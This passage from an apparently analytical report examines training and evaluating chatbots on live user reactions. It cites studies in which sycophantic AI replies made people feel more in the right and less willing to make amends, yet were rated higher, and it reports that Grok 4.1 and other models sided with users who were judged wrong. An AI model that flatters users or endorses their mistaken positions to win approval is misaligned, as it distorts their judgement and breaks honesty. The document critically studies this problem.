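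Frequent use may be a bad sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use needn't be the cause, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that measures satisfaction by how often people visit will rate these users as its most satisfied.

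In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer for people in distress. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day (Fortune, 2026), and some protested. Their attachment had lasted for months, so it was more than short-term approval, but we can't tell from it or from the protests whether the model was good for them.

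In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. This goal is close to helpfulness as this report defines it. OpenAI says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is much easier to measure.

### Flattery and judgement

The GPT-4o episode had no control group against which to measure harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a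 conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after the other replies.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
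|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Those effects were still well beyond chance, with 95% intervals of 0.81 to 1.26 and 0.22 to 0.75 points.

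People nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, according to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the live chat, the quality gap was 0.46 points. Judging from the interval around that figure, and assuming roughly normal ratings, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other about 59% of the time. LSC-DPO's benchmark lead over DPO corresponded to about 55%. A developer comparing training methods by users' ratings could therefore easily pick one that trained its model to side with the user.

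Correcting for style wouldn't solve this. Warm and machine-like replies had similar effects on people's judgement, so an answer can be flattering in a neutral tone, without any emoji or exclamation marks that a regression could adjust for.

The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show that anyone failed to apologise. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Part of the gap between the two chatbots may also come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. But the imagined conflicts had an outside verdict, and people moved further from it after reading the answer that they rated more highly in the first of those experiments.

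The problem extends beyond a chatbot built for an experiment. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

A later release raised the same concern. In November 2025 xAI quietly gave some users early versions of Grok 4.1, and in blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI had used reasoning models as judges to score answers during training, so gains with an LLM judge may have carried over to live users' preferences. But the comparison was between whole models, and training against those judges was only one possible cause. The Decoder reported that sycophancy had also risen. Gizmodo reported sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23 for the model's two versions,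 on a scale where lower is better.

### Real requests, selected reactions

The argument for live feedback is still good. Han and colleagues point out that users bring their own goals, and Jackson and colleagues at Cursor add that a computer is easier to simulate than a user. It is also harder to get bad code past a programmer who needs it to work than past a benchmark, and the programmer will complain or undo the edit. OpenAI found thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

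Measuring answers by live users' reactions works best where users soon discover whether an answer was good. When code breaks, the user complains the same day. But someone who gets bad advice about their marriage may react with a heart, and the developer may never learn of the consequences.

Training on hearts also creates a selection problem. It fails Zhang and Ranganath's prevalence condition because prompts count in proportion to how often people react to the answers. Hearts cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, so a training method that made the model warmer could win even if most requests were about spreadsheets. A/B tests that count every user avoid this problem, but they usually measure visits or messages instead of opinions.

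Nie and colleagues compromise by keeping annotators' preferences as the main reward. They use predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select example answers for supervised fine-tuning. This limits how strongly training can optimize for a flawed signal. They still use A/B tests to judge whether the new model is better for engagement.

### What companies publish

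Companies run far more of these tests than they describe. According to personal notes on the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users millions of times a day to choose between two answers, and trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions trained heavily on such signals reportedly showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The underlying figures would be very useful for comparing users' satisfaction with the model's ability, but neither of OpenAI's accounts of the April update gives any A/B result as a number.

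Other companies leave out different details. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their plot of predicted and actual hearts. Nie and colleagues give percentage changes without saying exactly what behaviour counts as engagement. Cursor's post about Composer gives no sample sizes or uncertainty intervals, and xAI doesn't report the number of comparisons behind its 64.78% figure. Companies also choose which tests to write about, and they rarely report a failed one, like version 12, unless it offers a lesson.

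None of these reports compares DPO with SimPO, or gives AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores for both sides of an A/B test. Outside researchers can't easily make these comparisons themselves, because live tests need so many prompts. If users give a heart to one message in a thousand, reliably detecting a 10% increase in that rate takes about 1.6 million prompts for each version, and detecting a 1% increase takes nearly 160 million.
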